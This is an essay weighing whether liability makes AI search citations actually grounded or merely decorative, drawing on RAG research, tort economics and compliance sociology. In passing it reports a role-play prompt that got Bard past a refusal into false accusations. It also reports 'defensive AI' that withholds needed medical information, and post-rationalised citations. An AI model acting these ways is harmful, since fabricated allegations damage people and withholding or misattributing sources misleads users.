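# Does liability make AI answers verifiable, or only make them look verifiable?

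## What it means for an AI answer to be verifiable, and who can be held responsible for it

Chatbots and AI search tools answer questions in prose, and many link to web pages that are supposed to support their answers. Google shows these answers, which it calls AI Overviews, alongside its ordinary search results, while OpenAI's ChatGPT and Perplexity give them in a chat window. In principle, readers can use the links to check the answers. In recent years, people harmed by false answers have started to sue, and some courts and legislatures have begun to treat the companies behind these tools as responsible for what the tools produce.

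### How a system makes a cited answer

A large language model, the kind of program behind these products, learns from a very large body of text and can answer many questions from that training alone, but it then has no source to show. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first fetches documents relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer with those documents as input. Google tells developers who build on its Gemini models that the model first determines whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it writes one or more queries, runs them and combines the results into a response, with annotations linking stretches of text to web addresses. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, a reasoning model can also open a page and look for a passage inside it, and it often consults more pages than it cites.

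*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers by Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), points out that standard RAG fetches documents but needs an added mechanism to cite them. One option is to have the model write the citations as it generates the answer. In the method described in OpenAI's *Citation formatting*, the developer gives each document or passage an identifier, the model writes that identifier after the sentence it belongs to, and ordinary software turns it into a link. Because the model generates these citations, they can be wrong in the same ways as its other text. OpenAI recommends instructing the model never to invent identifiers.

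The other common option is to let the model finish and then look for pages that match what it wrote. A second pass can also check the answer. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a tool that compares a finished answer with supplied facts and returns citations, along with a score from 0 to 1 for how well the facts support each claim. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) describes another approach, in which the model has to pick its evidence before it writes anything. This is slow because it requires several calls to the model.

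The evidence doesn't clearly show that adding citations after an answer is written works worse than generating them with the text. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on four datasets in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*. Human reviewers found every claim backed by its cited source in 78% of answers when the citations were added afterwards, against 69% when the model wrote them along with the text. Nearly all the tests used one small model with 8 billion parameters, so the gap may not carry over to current commercial systems.

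*Grounding* means producing claims from sources and checking them against those sources. The *citation display* is the visible links, footnotes and source cards, which can exist with or without grounding. Developer rules treat the two differently. OpenAI requires anyone who displays its web results to show the citations as "prominent, clickable links", but it offers its wording on accuracy, such as that each citation must reflect what the source contains, as optional text for the developer's own prompt. Google gives developers "complete control" over how they display sources.

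### Verifiable, correct, faithful

An answer is *verifiable* when a reader can check, with reasonable effort, whether the sources it gives support each claim. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) brought the term into the study of AI search in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They took it from Wikipedia, whose editors require the sources provided to fully support every statement.

The condition about effort matters because a cited 300-page report may contain the right fact but take the reader an afternoon to search. In the survey and interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants valued sources highly, yet some admitted that clicking through could feel like too much trouble. Interviewees suggested showing the relevant excerpt beside the answer. The choice of what to cite matters for the same reason. OpenAI contrasts citing a whole employee handbook with citing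 the exact lines that contain the rule, and notes that the second is harder for models.

Whether a source supports a claim is separate from whether the claim is true. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed the test that most later work uses. A passage *P* supports a claim *s* if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". In their example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album. It supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, even though the reader has to work out his age from the two dates. If the passage had given the wrong birth date, a wrong age would have passed the test. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures.

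*Citation correctness* means that the cited source supports the claim. *Citation faithfulness* means that the model relied on that source to produce the claim, rather than attaching it afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" Suppose the system retrieves a page stating that the capital is Berlin. The model may take the answer from the page, or it may produce "Berlin" from its training and then cite the page because the page agrees. The citation is correct in both cases but faithful only in the first, and the reader sees the same sentence and link in both.

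Wallat and colleagues use the term *post-rationalisation* for when a model answers from what it learned in training and then finds a source that fits. Such a citation can be incorrect as well as unfaithful. For example, a model that matches on the word "Berlin" might cite a retrieved page about the city's nightlife that doesn't support its answer. They formally define a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Citations that a system adds to a finished answer always fail the last condition, so they are "unfaithful to the model by design".

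An answer can be fully verifiable even if its citations were added afterwards. A reader who opens the page about Berlin and finds the fact there has lost nothing, whatever happened inside the model. But a reader who doesn't open the page may wrongly take a post-rationalised link as evidence of where the answer came from. Such links give no reason to trust the claims that nobody checked.

### Citation recall and citation precision

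Liu and colleagues measured verifiability in two ways. *Citation recall* is the share of claims fully supported by their citations. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their claim. An invented answer about a fictional bridge, containing five claims and six citations, shows how to calculate both.

| Claim in the answer | Pages cited | What the pages contain | Claim fully supported? | Citations that count |
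|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | A | The opening date, 1931 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It is 410 metres long and carries two railway tracks. | B, C | The length in B, the number of tracks in C | Yes, by B and C together | 2 of 2 |
| Ines Carrow designed it. | D, E | Carrow's name as designer in D; a different bridge in E | Yes, by D | 1 of 2 |
| It closed for repairs in 2019. | F | A closure for repairs, dated 2017 | No | 0 of 1 |
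| About 9,000 people cross it each day. | None | | No | None |

Three of the five claims have full support, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 4/6, or about 67%. The second and fourth rows show how partial support is scored. Pages B and C each cover half a sentence, and both count because together they cover all of it and neither does so alone. Page F covers the closure in its sentence but not the year, and no other citation supplies the year, so F doesn't count. The harmonic mean of precision and recall, which Liu and colleagues call citation F1, is about 63%.

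Precision and recall need to be read together, because a system can score high on one and low on the other. A system that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. If it instead made ten claims and cited only one, correctly, its precision would be 100% and its recall 10%.

Deciding what counts as a claim is a less obvious difficulty. Liu and colleagues include every statement about the external world, even "The Pope is Catholic", reasoning that what seems obvious to one reader may not be to another. Google Cloud's checking tool instead classes some claims as needing no check and returns no citation for them. This is sensible for small talk, but it gives whoever sets the classification some power over the score. If the sentence about daily crossings is not counted, the bridge answer's recall rises from 60% to 75%, even though its text is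 the same.

Neither score measures whether a claim is true, whether the model used the page it cites, or how long a reader would need to find the passage. Even so, audits of real products (discussed in a later section) mostly report some version of these two scores.

### Who can be liable, and on what grounds

Several parties can be held responsible for a wrong answer. The *provider*, such as Google or OpenAI, runs the model or the answer service. A *deploying business* offers a model to its own customers, as an insurer does with a chatbot on its help page. A *professional user*, such as a lawyer or a doctor, acts on an answer on someone else's behalf. *Liability pressure* is the cost that a provider or professional user can expect from legal responsibility for wrong answers. It operates alongside *market pressure*, which is the gain or loss of users, customers and insurance cover from how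 reliable the answers are or seem.

Defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation, has produced some of the most visible cases against providers. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a suit over false sexual assault accusations that he attributes to Google's Bard chatbot (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). The judge wrote of "a new frontier for defamation law" but relied on ordinary precedents at this early stage, and she has not found Google liable. A Munich court went further and treated AI Overviews as Google's own words (Stanciuc, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, 2026). Google said it would appeal.

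In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of a reasonable standard and so caused the loss. They can in principle bring the claim against any of the parties, such as a provider that released a system it knew to be unreliable, a business whose chatbot misstated the terms of a policy, or an accountant who filed a figure without looking it up.

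Product liability removes the need to prove fault. The EU has had such rules since 1985 and revised them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Under the revised directive, software, including AI systems, counts as a product from 9 December 2026, and faulty updates can trigger liability for as long as the manufacturer controls the software (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), which leaves a large gap for AI answers. An answer that led someone to take a dangerous dose might fall under the directive, but one that cost them a tax refund would not. Contracts can also shift losses, and ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses its AI agent causes with the customer.

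A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have dealt with AI more specifically, but it was withdrawn. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the firms that build, adapt and sell a system. Lawmakers disagree about reviving such rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

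Under misleading advertising law, a provider that markets its tool as error-free, or as backing every answer with a source, may be liable for that claim even if no particular answer harmed anyone. Professional discipline applies to the individual professional. A court or licensing body can punish a lawyer for citing a nonexistent legal authority in a filing, whatever the software's maker promised.

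These grounds for liability give providers different incentives. A negligence case depends largely on what the defendant did to prevent the error, so a provider has reason to keep a record of its checks. Under strict product liability, care is not a defence in itself, so a provider has to cause less harm to reduce the damages it pays. A provider worried about advertising law can promise less.

Buchmann and Gurevych separate *response failure*, where the answer is wrong, from *citation failure*, where the answer is right but the citations don't provide complete evidence for it. Most of these grounds for liability concern wrong answers. A true statement with a useless link rarely injures anyone, so it rarely leads to a claim. Liability therefore affects citations mostly indirectly, through the provider's efforts to avoid wrong answers or through any weight a judge gives to the links.

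### Three ways to respond

Liability pressure could lead providers to ground their answers in sources, or only to show more links. No known study directly measures the effect of liability on citation quality, so this effect has to be inferred from related evidence, such as audits of citations, experiments on readers, court rulings and the history of other regulated trades.

A provider under pressure can improve the grounding. For the bridge answer, that means finding a page with the right repair date, correcting the sentence to match, and either finding a source for the figure for daily crossings or leaving it out. This takes searches and computing time, and the user waits somewhat longer for the answer.

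It can also increase the number of citations without improving the support for the answer. Attaching two irrelevant pages to the claim about daily crossings leaves recall at 60% but lowers precision to 50%. A reader who never clicks then sees a source for every sentence. Organisational researchers use the term *symbolic compliance* for adopting the signs of obedience without the practice.

A provider can also avoid liability by warning that AI makes mistakes or by having its system refuse to answer. A warning doesn't change recall or precision, and a refusal isn't counted in either. When Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to four search engines in 2023, NeevaAI declined 22.7% of them and the other three declined fewer than 0.5% each. NeevaAI declined more because of its design. Its answers appeared above ordinary search results, so a user who got no answer still had the results. If a provider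 makes a chatbot refuse questions to avoid lawsuits, its users may have nothing to check.

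## The case that liability produces real grounding

Supporters of liability for AI answers start from the principle that whoever could have prevented an error at the lowest cost should pay for the harm it causes. Economists of law call that party the *least-cost avoider*. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, give the example of a contract, where the drafter can word a clause more clearly or the other side can read it more carefully. Doing both would be wasteful, so the loss from a misunderstanding should fall on whichever side could have avoided it at lower cost.

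Someone has to check the claims in a cited AI answer against the cited pages. The provider has already fetched those pages and can check the claims with software like Google Cloud's. A reader has to open each page and look for the passage. If that took two minutes per answer, the readers of a billion answers would spend about 33 million hours on it. The provider can also fix a recurring fault once for everybody. Readers are better placed to check mainly when an answer depends on something about them, such as another medicine they take.

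The deterrence argument adds the claim that a provider expecting to pay for its errors will spend money to prevent them. Scholars disagree about how well deterrence works across tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence and defamation. Schwartz describes a camp of "realists" who think tort law fails to deter.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa themselves find a weakness in the principle. Care by either party protects both, so if neither knows whom a court will blame, each has a reason to leave it to the other. Their argument concerns strangers, such as two drivers, who don't know how easily the other can take care. A provider can be fairly confident that it can check answers more easily than its readers can, but not that a court will agree. A court in Munich rejected Google's argument that users should check AI Overviews for themselves, but until the rule is settled, a provider may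 still hope that the reader's failure to check will excuse its own.

More than two parties may also be involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a party with no exposure to liability has an incentive to spend too little on prevention. It argues that under current law, the person who approves a system's last step bears a legal risk that the designer of a faulty retrieval layer does not. For example, a lawyer who signs a filing can catch an invented case, but only the company that built the search tool can stop it from fetching the wrong documents.

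### The precautions a lawsuit could demand

In *Large Libel Models* (2023), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh describes how liability might deter false accusations by AI systems. He borrows from the law on defective designs, in which an injured person points to a precaution the maker could reasonably have built in. His main example is a program that checks whether a quotation exists before the system outputs it.

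Volokh suggests more precautions in a blog instalment of the article, *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. When he asked GPT-4 which American law professors had criminal convictions, its answer named a real professor and mentioned plagiarism allegations. When he asked for details, the reply withdrew the allegations and included an apology. A company could ask for details automatically whenever an answer seems to accuse someone. Volokh also suggests that, if checking quotations proves infeasible, a system could stop using quotation marks, because readers take them to mean that the words are real. That would make an invented quotation less damaging, but the claim inside it would be no better supported. Even a supporter of liability, then, includes both checks and changes of presentation among the reasonable precautions.

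Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, agree that legal rules influence engineering, but worry about the direction of that influence. They would base liability for AI defamation on whether the company designed the system with standard practices for reducing false speech, rather than on what it knew or intended. Companies that did so would have a *safe harbour* protecting them from liability. One practice they propose is that a search engine shouldn't rely on a purely generative model when it purports to identify things on the internet. This would make retrieval close to a legal expectation.

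They caution that retrieval alone would not be enough. A model can still misstate a page it has retrieved, and even direct quotation can go badly wrong. In one example they found, Google answered a search for what to do when someone has a seizure by extracting a page's list of things *not* to do.

Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, offers a qualified defence of negligence as the main tort for governing the large models behind these products, because it is general and flexible. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders support liability with fewer reservations in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), calling it one of the most important ways for the public to demand accuracy. They argue that a company is responsible for mistakes in summaries written by people it hires, so excusing it when a machine writes the summaries would reward it for replacing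 those people. They cite tests in which about 10% of AI Overviews contained mistakes, and calculate that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That number is too high because it assumes that every search brings up an overview, but a far smaller one would still leave plenty of errors to sue over. They would welcome Google having to invest until defamatory mistakes are exceedingly rare.

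### What a check is worth to the provider

How much checking liability encourages depends on what a check costs and how much liability it removes. In an invented example, a provider gives one billion answers a year and expects errors in them to cost it $10 million in damages, settlements and legal fees, or one cent an answer. An automated check that prevents 60% of that cost saves $6 million, so it pays for itself if it costs less than 0.6 cents an answer.

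Now suppose that showing links, without any checking, would halve the liability. Links cost very little, so the provider adds them first. The same check would then save $3 million of the remaining $5 million, and its break-even price would fall to $0.003. Because links alone reduced the liability, a provider that would have paid $0.004 for a check no longer has a reason to buy it.

Whether this result is bad depends on why the links reduce liability. If readers follow them and catch half of the harmful errors, less harm occurs and checking the answers would prevent less of it. But if readers ignore the links and courts are merely more lenient because the provider showed them, the errors do as much harm as before.

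An average also hides how unevenly legal risk is spread across the answers. Suppose 20 million of the billion answers accuse named people or give risky instructions, and these account for $9 million of the original $10 million.

| Answers the provider might check | Expected liability | Saving from the check | Break-even price per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 billion, with no credit for links | $10 million | $6 million | $0.006 |
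| All 1 billion, after links halve the liability | $5 million | $3 million | $0.003 |
| The riskiest 20 million, with no credit for links | $9 million | $5.4 million | $0.27 |
| The other 980 million, with no credit for links | $1 million | $0.6 million | About $0.0006 |

A provider does better to run a $0.002 check only on risky answers, even if checking every answer looks worthwhile. It could afford a much more thorough check on those answers. Volokh's idea of rechecking only apparent accusations works this way. So liability could deter the errors it targets and still leave most citations roughly as they were.

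These figures also leave out market pressure. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that product liability is often unwarranted where market forces and regulation are already strong, partly because getting a dollar to a victim takes more than a dollar in legal expenses. Their argument is weaker if users can't tell good answers from bad ones. Users who never open an answer's sources are unlikely to switch providers when those sources don't support its claims.

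### Errors that injure nobody who could sue

Most unsupported claims will never lead to a lawsuit, and the economics of accidents treats this as a serious problem. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Steven Shavell lets *x* stand for what a party spends on care, *p(x)* for the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* for the harm. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

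*x + p(x)h*.

A party that faces only liability looks at a different sum. It pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability *q*, and it can't pay more than its assets, *y*. It therefore minimises

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*.

If the chance of being sued for a harm, *q*, is 5%, a company with ample assets treats a harm of $1,000 as if it were $50. In Shavell's model, parties take too little care whenever *q* is less than one or the harm exceeds their assets. For Google, the problem is a low *q* rather than a lack of assets. Shavell expects few suits where a harm is hard to trace to its source or spread over many people, and the harms from wrong AI answers are often both. A reader who misses a deadline because of a wrong answer and pays an $80 penalty won't hire a lawyer, and may not remember where the date came from.

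In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) think that the greatest danger comes from *careless speech*, their term for the subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biased answers that a model delivers in a confident tone. Careless speech does cumulative damage to science, education and shared knowledge. They reviewed European law on physical and psychological harm, reputation, privacy and discrimination, and found that careless speech does not fit cleanly into any of it. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Wachter said that current incentives favour reducing developers' liability over making the technology more truthful.

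Their remedy is a legal duty on providers to align their models with the truth and to draw on a plurality of sources, whether or not anyone has a claim for damages. Shavell's model similarly favours combining liability with regulation in many cases, though adding liability to regulation achieves nothing if lawsuits are unlikely enough. Regulation's weakness in the model is that regulators know less about each party's risks than the party does. Shavell returned to this trade-off in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), where differences in knowledge and the chance of escaping suit are two of the four factors that decide between the approaches.

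Even people with serious injuries may be unable to win a claim. An American appeals court rejected a suit against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia that allegedly gave misleading information about the deadliest species. In *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies*, Volokh describes the law on such falsehoods as unclear, with few other cases to go by.

Plaintiffs are easiest to find in defamation, because a false accusation has an identifiable victim with a reason to fight it. Yet American public figures must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Henderson and colleagues doubt that a software design could meet this test. They also point out that the test can discourage checking, because a company that studies and corrects its model's false statements may create evidence that it knew about them. According to Bloomberg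 Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, most American suits over AI defamation have ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement. In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) propose requiring providers to keep search records for a limited time to help plaintiffs prove harm to their reputations, which in Shavell's terms would raise *q*. But they would also treat a provider more leniently, as a mere distributor of information, once it kept those records and warned its users about errors.

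Jurors may weaken the incentive further. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), about a third of mock jurors blamed the AI system itself in at least one scenario, and some of that blame spilled over onto the victim or the user. Software has no money to pay damages, so when jurors assign fault to it, the victim can receive less and the companies can pay less. The paper proposes joint and several liability among negligent deployers and users, which lets a victim collect full damages from any one of them.

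The best reply to all this is that checks built for cases likely to lead to lawsuits can protect other people too. Volokh thinks that if the law required a quotation checker for libel, it might make sense to use it on all quotations, including an invented one attributed to a medical source. Much of the cost of such a tool is in building it. But each check costs money to run, and a provider that can tell which answers carry legal risk has a financial reason to skip the rest.

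### Cheaper ways to avoid a lawsuit

A provider can also try to reduce its liability without improving any answer, and the easiest way is to add a warning. Henderson and colleagues expect that, under a negligence standard, some companies would add boilerplate warnings and then argue that nobody could reasonably have relied on the output. Wachter and colleagues collected examples of such notices. In one, Google's help text for its Gemini chatbot recommended that users check an answer with a button that searches the web for similar content, then warned that this content may contradict the answer.

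Disclaimers are popular but give limited protection against libel claims. In *Large Libel Models*, Volokh compares them to a newspaper calling a man a child molester and adding that this might be inaccurate, which wouldn't protect the newspaper. A chatbot's terms of use also can't waive the rights of a third party who never agreed to them. Courts may be more receptive to disclaimers than Volokh is, since the law firm Benesch, discussing a 2025 ruling for OpenAI, counts a chatbot's disclaimer of accuracy in the company's favour. Contract terms are more useful against a provider's own customers, as with JPMorgan's AI agent, where the customer pays for errors.

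A company that fears liability is safer withholding an answer than adding a warning to it. In his instalment on the aggregate costs of liability, Volokh predicts that fear of juries and legal bills would lead companies to limit output that mentions real people, even when it is accurate. Henderson and colleagues imagine models that produce only positive statements about people, which could conceal the truth about a sexual predator. In Search Engine Journal's *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, written after the Munich ruling, the web consultant Slobodan Manić extends the prediction to businesses. He expects answer engines to hedge about businesses whose identity is ambiguous, or to stop naming them. He admits that no platform has announced such a change, and the remedy he recommends, making websites easier for machines to read, is the field he works in.

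If his prediction came true, it would be partly good for grounding. An engine that drops a claim because it can't find support is doing what a careful editor would do. But it might also drop a claim it could support because the subject might sue, and a reader can't tell from the gap why the claim is missing. Refusals can also be easy to bypass. In 2023 Google's Bard declined to say what Peter Henderson was accused of, but when the same question began with "Be a great private investigator", it produced detailed, false allegations of academic misconduct.

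Disclaimers in AI medical answers have become rarer, the reverse of what one would expect if liability mainly produced defensive display, since the potential injuries are grave and a disclaimer takes only one sentence. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) reports tests from early 2025 in which models released between 2022 and 2025 were asked 500 patient questions, three times each. Explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

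The pattern across topics doesn't look like legal caution either. Over all years and models, 12.6% of answers about mental health had a disclaimer, compared with 2.5% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions, where a wrong answer can do direct physical harm. None of the 2025 models' medication answers had one. On medical images, models with more accurate diagnoses tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Providers may have judged that better models needed fewer warnings, or newer models may have been both more accurate and less likely to give warnings.

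These results count against the idea that legal risk simply makes providers add more warnings, but they don't rule out a subtler effect. The 2022 results come from only one model. Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor, which may offer some of the same legal protection. They also tested the models through the developer interface, so they would have missed any permanent notice at the bottom of a consumer chat window, such as the one Henderson and colleagues saw in ChatGPT. Providers may have moved warnings out of the answers and into such notices. The study can't show why warnings declined, and users' dislike of repetitive warnings is as plausible a cause as providers' legal concerns.

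Withheld information is harder to notice than a missing disclaimer. Gringras's benchmark *IatroBench* (2026) tests whether models leave out medical information that a patient needs. According to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), six leading models answered 60 clinical scenarios ten times each, giving 3,600 responses. A standard AI grader found no harm by omission in 73% of the responses where a physician had found it. A provider that relied on a grader like this could mistake withholding for safety. The benchmark distinguishes withholding that a model learned in safety training from text that a filter removed afterwards and from incompetence. It doesn't show that fear of lawsuits motivated the training or the filters.

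Gringras calls the wider problem "defensive AI" and argues that it may defeat its own purpose. American law can hold people liable if they undertake to help someone and then do it carelessly. On his reading, a system that recognises a life-threatening condition but suppresses the finding could expose its provider to such a claim. If courts agreed, refusing to answer could also expose providers to liability, which would give them more reason to invest in accurate answers.

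## The case that liability produces displays

The deterrence argument assumes that a provider can lower its legal costs only by making fewer harmful errors. If courts, regulators and customers respond to the appearance of care as much as to care itself, a provider can get much of the same benefit by showing links. Sociologists and legal scholars have studied this possibility at schools, hospitals, employers and banks since the 1970s. Their work wasn't about AI citations, so applying it here is an inference, and how far it holds depends on how much a link has in common with, say, a company's complaints procedure.

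### Formal structure as ceremony

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's *formal structure* (its departments, written policies and programmes) from its members' daily work. Researchers who looked inside organisations kept finding rules that people broke, decisions that nobody carried out and inspections too vague to control anything, although earlier theorists had assumed that formal structure spread because it coordinated work well.

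Meyer and Rowan's explanation was that formal structure also earns *legitimacy*. Investors, regulators and courts trust an organisation that has the expected procedures, and suspect one that lacks them of negligence. Meyer and Rowan called these shared expectations "myths" because people take the procedures for granted whatever results they produce. A procedure can be a myth in this sense and still be useful.

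Several of their examples involve liability. An organisation needs No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, "regardless of their enforcement". A company may attach an econometric analysis to its plans to reassure investors, even if nobody reads or believes it. If the plans fail, the managers can cite the analysis to show that they were prudent. Links under a wrong answer could likewise reassure the reader beforehand and suggest afterwards that the provider had taken care.

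Organisations often face a conflict between looking proper and working well, and they cope by letting their appearance diverge from their actual work. This is called *decoupling*. Meyer and Rowan describe managers who leave the work to professionals without checking it closely, and institutions that replace measurable goals with vaguer ones, so that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". Performance data disappear, and inspection becomes a ritual. Outsiders such as accrediting bodies, boards of trustees and government agencies accept credentials at face value, because that is more stable than inspecting.

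A citation policy can fail in two ways. A provider might require every citation to support its sentence but never check whether it does. Or it might check every answer with an automated grader that misses most of the errors. In the second case, the staff follow the policy and may sincerely believe they have solved the problem.

Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations in one industry to look alike on paper while differing considerably in practice. AI search products would then all show similar numbered links but differ widely in how often the cited pages support the text. This pattern wouldn't prove that legal pressure caused it, since designers copy each other for many reasons. Uniformly good citations across products would count against the theory.

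Checks can also become ceremonial. Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when medical, environmental, teaching and many other kinds of audit joined financial audits. He traces it to political demands. His concern is relevant to the supposedly better alternative to showing links. A provider might publish a grounding score from its own tool that is high only because the tool skips many claims as needing no check. A reader can at least open a link, but has no way to check how the tool produced such a score.

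### How courts come to accept a symbol

Meyer and Rowan say fairly little about what judges do. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this in American employment law. She argued that courts come to accept as compliance the symbols that regulated organisations themselves devised. She called this *legal endogeneity*, because part of the law's content comes from the organisations it is supposed to govern. Her book *Working Law* (2016) follows the process stage by stage. A good example is the internal grievance procedure, which lets employees complain to the company before or instead of going to court.

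The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but didn't clearly define "discrimination". Employers therefore had to work out for themselves what the word meant and how to measure their compliance, according to *Organizations and Law*, the podcast Talking About Organizations' summary of a 1992 article by Edelman.

Personnel managers and employment lawyers then warned employers about lawsuits and recommended protections such as grievance procedures. They had a stake in this advice, because an employer that worries more about lawsuits needs more personnel managers and lawyers.

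The recommended structures spread from firm to firm. Once most large employers have a grievance procedure, an employer without one looks careless, whether or not the procedure does any good.

Next, managers reinterpret the duty, a stage that Edelman calls the *managerialization* of law. The people who handle complaints work for the company and tend to see problems as managers do. They may treat a discrimination complaint as a personality clash and settle it with a transfer or training. The employee may be better off, but nobody has decided whether the employer broke the law.

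Finally, people start to rely on the structure in disputes, and courts defer to it. Employees complain internally when they might have sued, and employers' lawyers cite the procedure as a defence. In 1998 the US Supreme Court accepted a version of that defence for some cases of harassment by supervisors. The employer has to show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided. A grievance procedure helps the employer show both. A judge can still ask whether the procedure works, but Edelman objects that judges too often infer fair treatment from its existence. Courts thus end up adopting a standard that began as employers' guess about what courts wanted.

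An AI search provider could make a similar two-part defence by presenting its links as evidence of care and arguing that the reader unreasonably failed to open them. Google tried something like the second argument in Munich and lost.

It is also easy to imagine companies reinterpreting a duty to support their claims as a duty to cite sources. Checking whether the sources support the claims in a billion answers takes far more work than checking whether each answer has a source, which a product team can report as a single percentage. OpenAI's rules for developers require clickable links but leave the wording on accuracy optional, which shows how having a source can become the firm requirement. This isn't evidence that anyone wrote the rules with lawsuits in mind.

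The timing fits the theory less well. All four search engines that Liu and colleagues tested in 2023 cited their sources before courts had said much about AI answers. Links seem to have begun as a product feature, whereas grievance procedures were a response to a vague law. So liability probably isn't the main reason links exist. But if a court gave providers credit for links, the links would become a legal safeguard, and providers would have a reason to keep them as they are.

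### Paying for the signs of care

In fields from environmental to securities law, American law reduces or removes a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme, such as a code of conduct with training and monitoring. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes reduce misconduct, and growing evidence that they don't.

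Her explanation is that a company can easily imitate the signs of an effective programme, and a judge looking back after something has gone wrong can't easily tell whether the programme worked. A company that profits from forbidden conduct can therefore adopt these signs, reduce its liability and continue the conduct. The signs also make it look more respectable to customers and investors, which weakens the market's penalty. If links worked like this, a provider could use them to relieve both liability pressure and market pressure.

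The federal guidelines for sentencing convicted companies show how hard it can be to expose a weak compliance programme. Under the version that Krawiec quotes, a company's failure to prevent the offence does not by itself mean that its programme was ineffective. This is reasonable, since even a good programme will miss some offences, but the offence is often the best evidence the court has. A court that applied the same reasoning to AI would say that one false citation doesn't show that a provider's citation system is bad. The court would be right, but the injured person, who has seen only one answer, would have little other evidence.

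Even a company with a real commitment to obeying the law has to spend money on the usual structures, because the law is so much harsher on companies without them. Krawiec cites an estimate that American companies spent $200 million to $300 million a year on diversity training, with mixed results. In AI search, a careful provider might give a short answer with two well-chosen links. If judges or buyers compared that provider with a rival that shows twelve, it might feel obliged to add ten more, which would make its answers harder to check.

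Krawiec thinks most managers are sincere about preventing violations, but she gives two reasons why a company might still settle for an ineffective programme. The first is that violations may be profitable because penalties are low or detection is poor. The second is that individual managers may gain from misconduct while the company bears most of the losses. An AI company could have the second problem if it judged its product team on speed and usage. The team would then have reason to resist a slow check, even one that saved the legal department money.

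In the earlier example of the provider with $10 million of expected liability, credit for links halved the most the provider would pay for a check. The example didn't explain why a court would give credit for links that prevented no harm. Krawiec would answer that the court can see the links but can't easily see how much harm they prevent.

### Do the conditions hold for citations?

Krawiec returned to the subject in *Let's Talk* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's book that applies it to financial regulation. She takes from Edelman three conditions that make symbolic compliance more likely and help persuade courts to accept it: the law is ambiguous, nobody has a clear way to measure its intended outcome, and intermediaries such as lawyers stand between the law and the organisations it governs. She argues that all three are prominent in finance. Powerful institutions there influence the law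 by lobbying before it passes and by interpreting and implementing it afterwards.

The law on AI answers is unsettled, more so for negligence than for defamation. A negligence claim depends on what counts as reasonable care, and there is no accepted standard for how much checking a citation needs, so providers have plenty of room to propose one. They have less room in defamation on the basic question of whether a statement about someone is false, and a court that treats an AI Overview as Google's own words, as the Munich court did, has less reason to ask how Google produced it. Henderson and colleagues' proposed safe harbour would make standard practices the legal test. This would encourage good engineering if the practices were demanding, but it is also where an industry's habits could most easily become law.

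The second condition is much more doubtful. If a company promotes few women, outsiders often can't tell whether it discriminated or had few women to choose from. For citations, however, Liu and colleagues' recall and precision measure the outcome fairly directly. People can disagree about which sentences count as claims, and no agreed score shows that a provider is careful, but these are smaller problems than identifying discrimination. The condition does hold for faithfulness, because a reader can't see whether the model used the page it cites.

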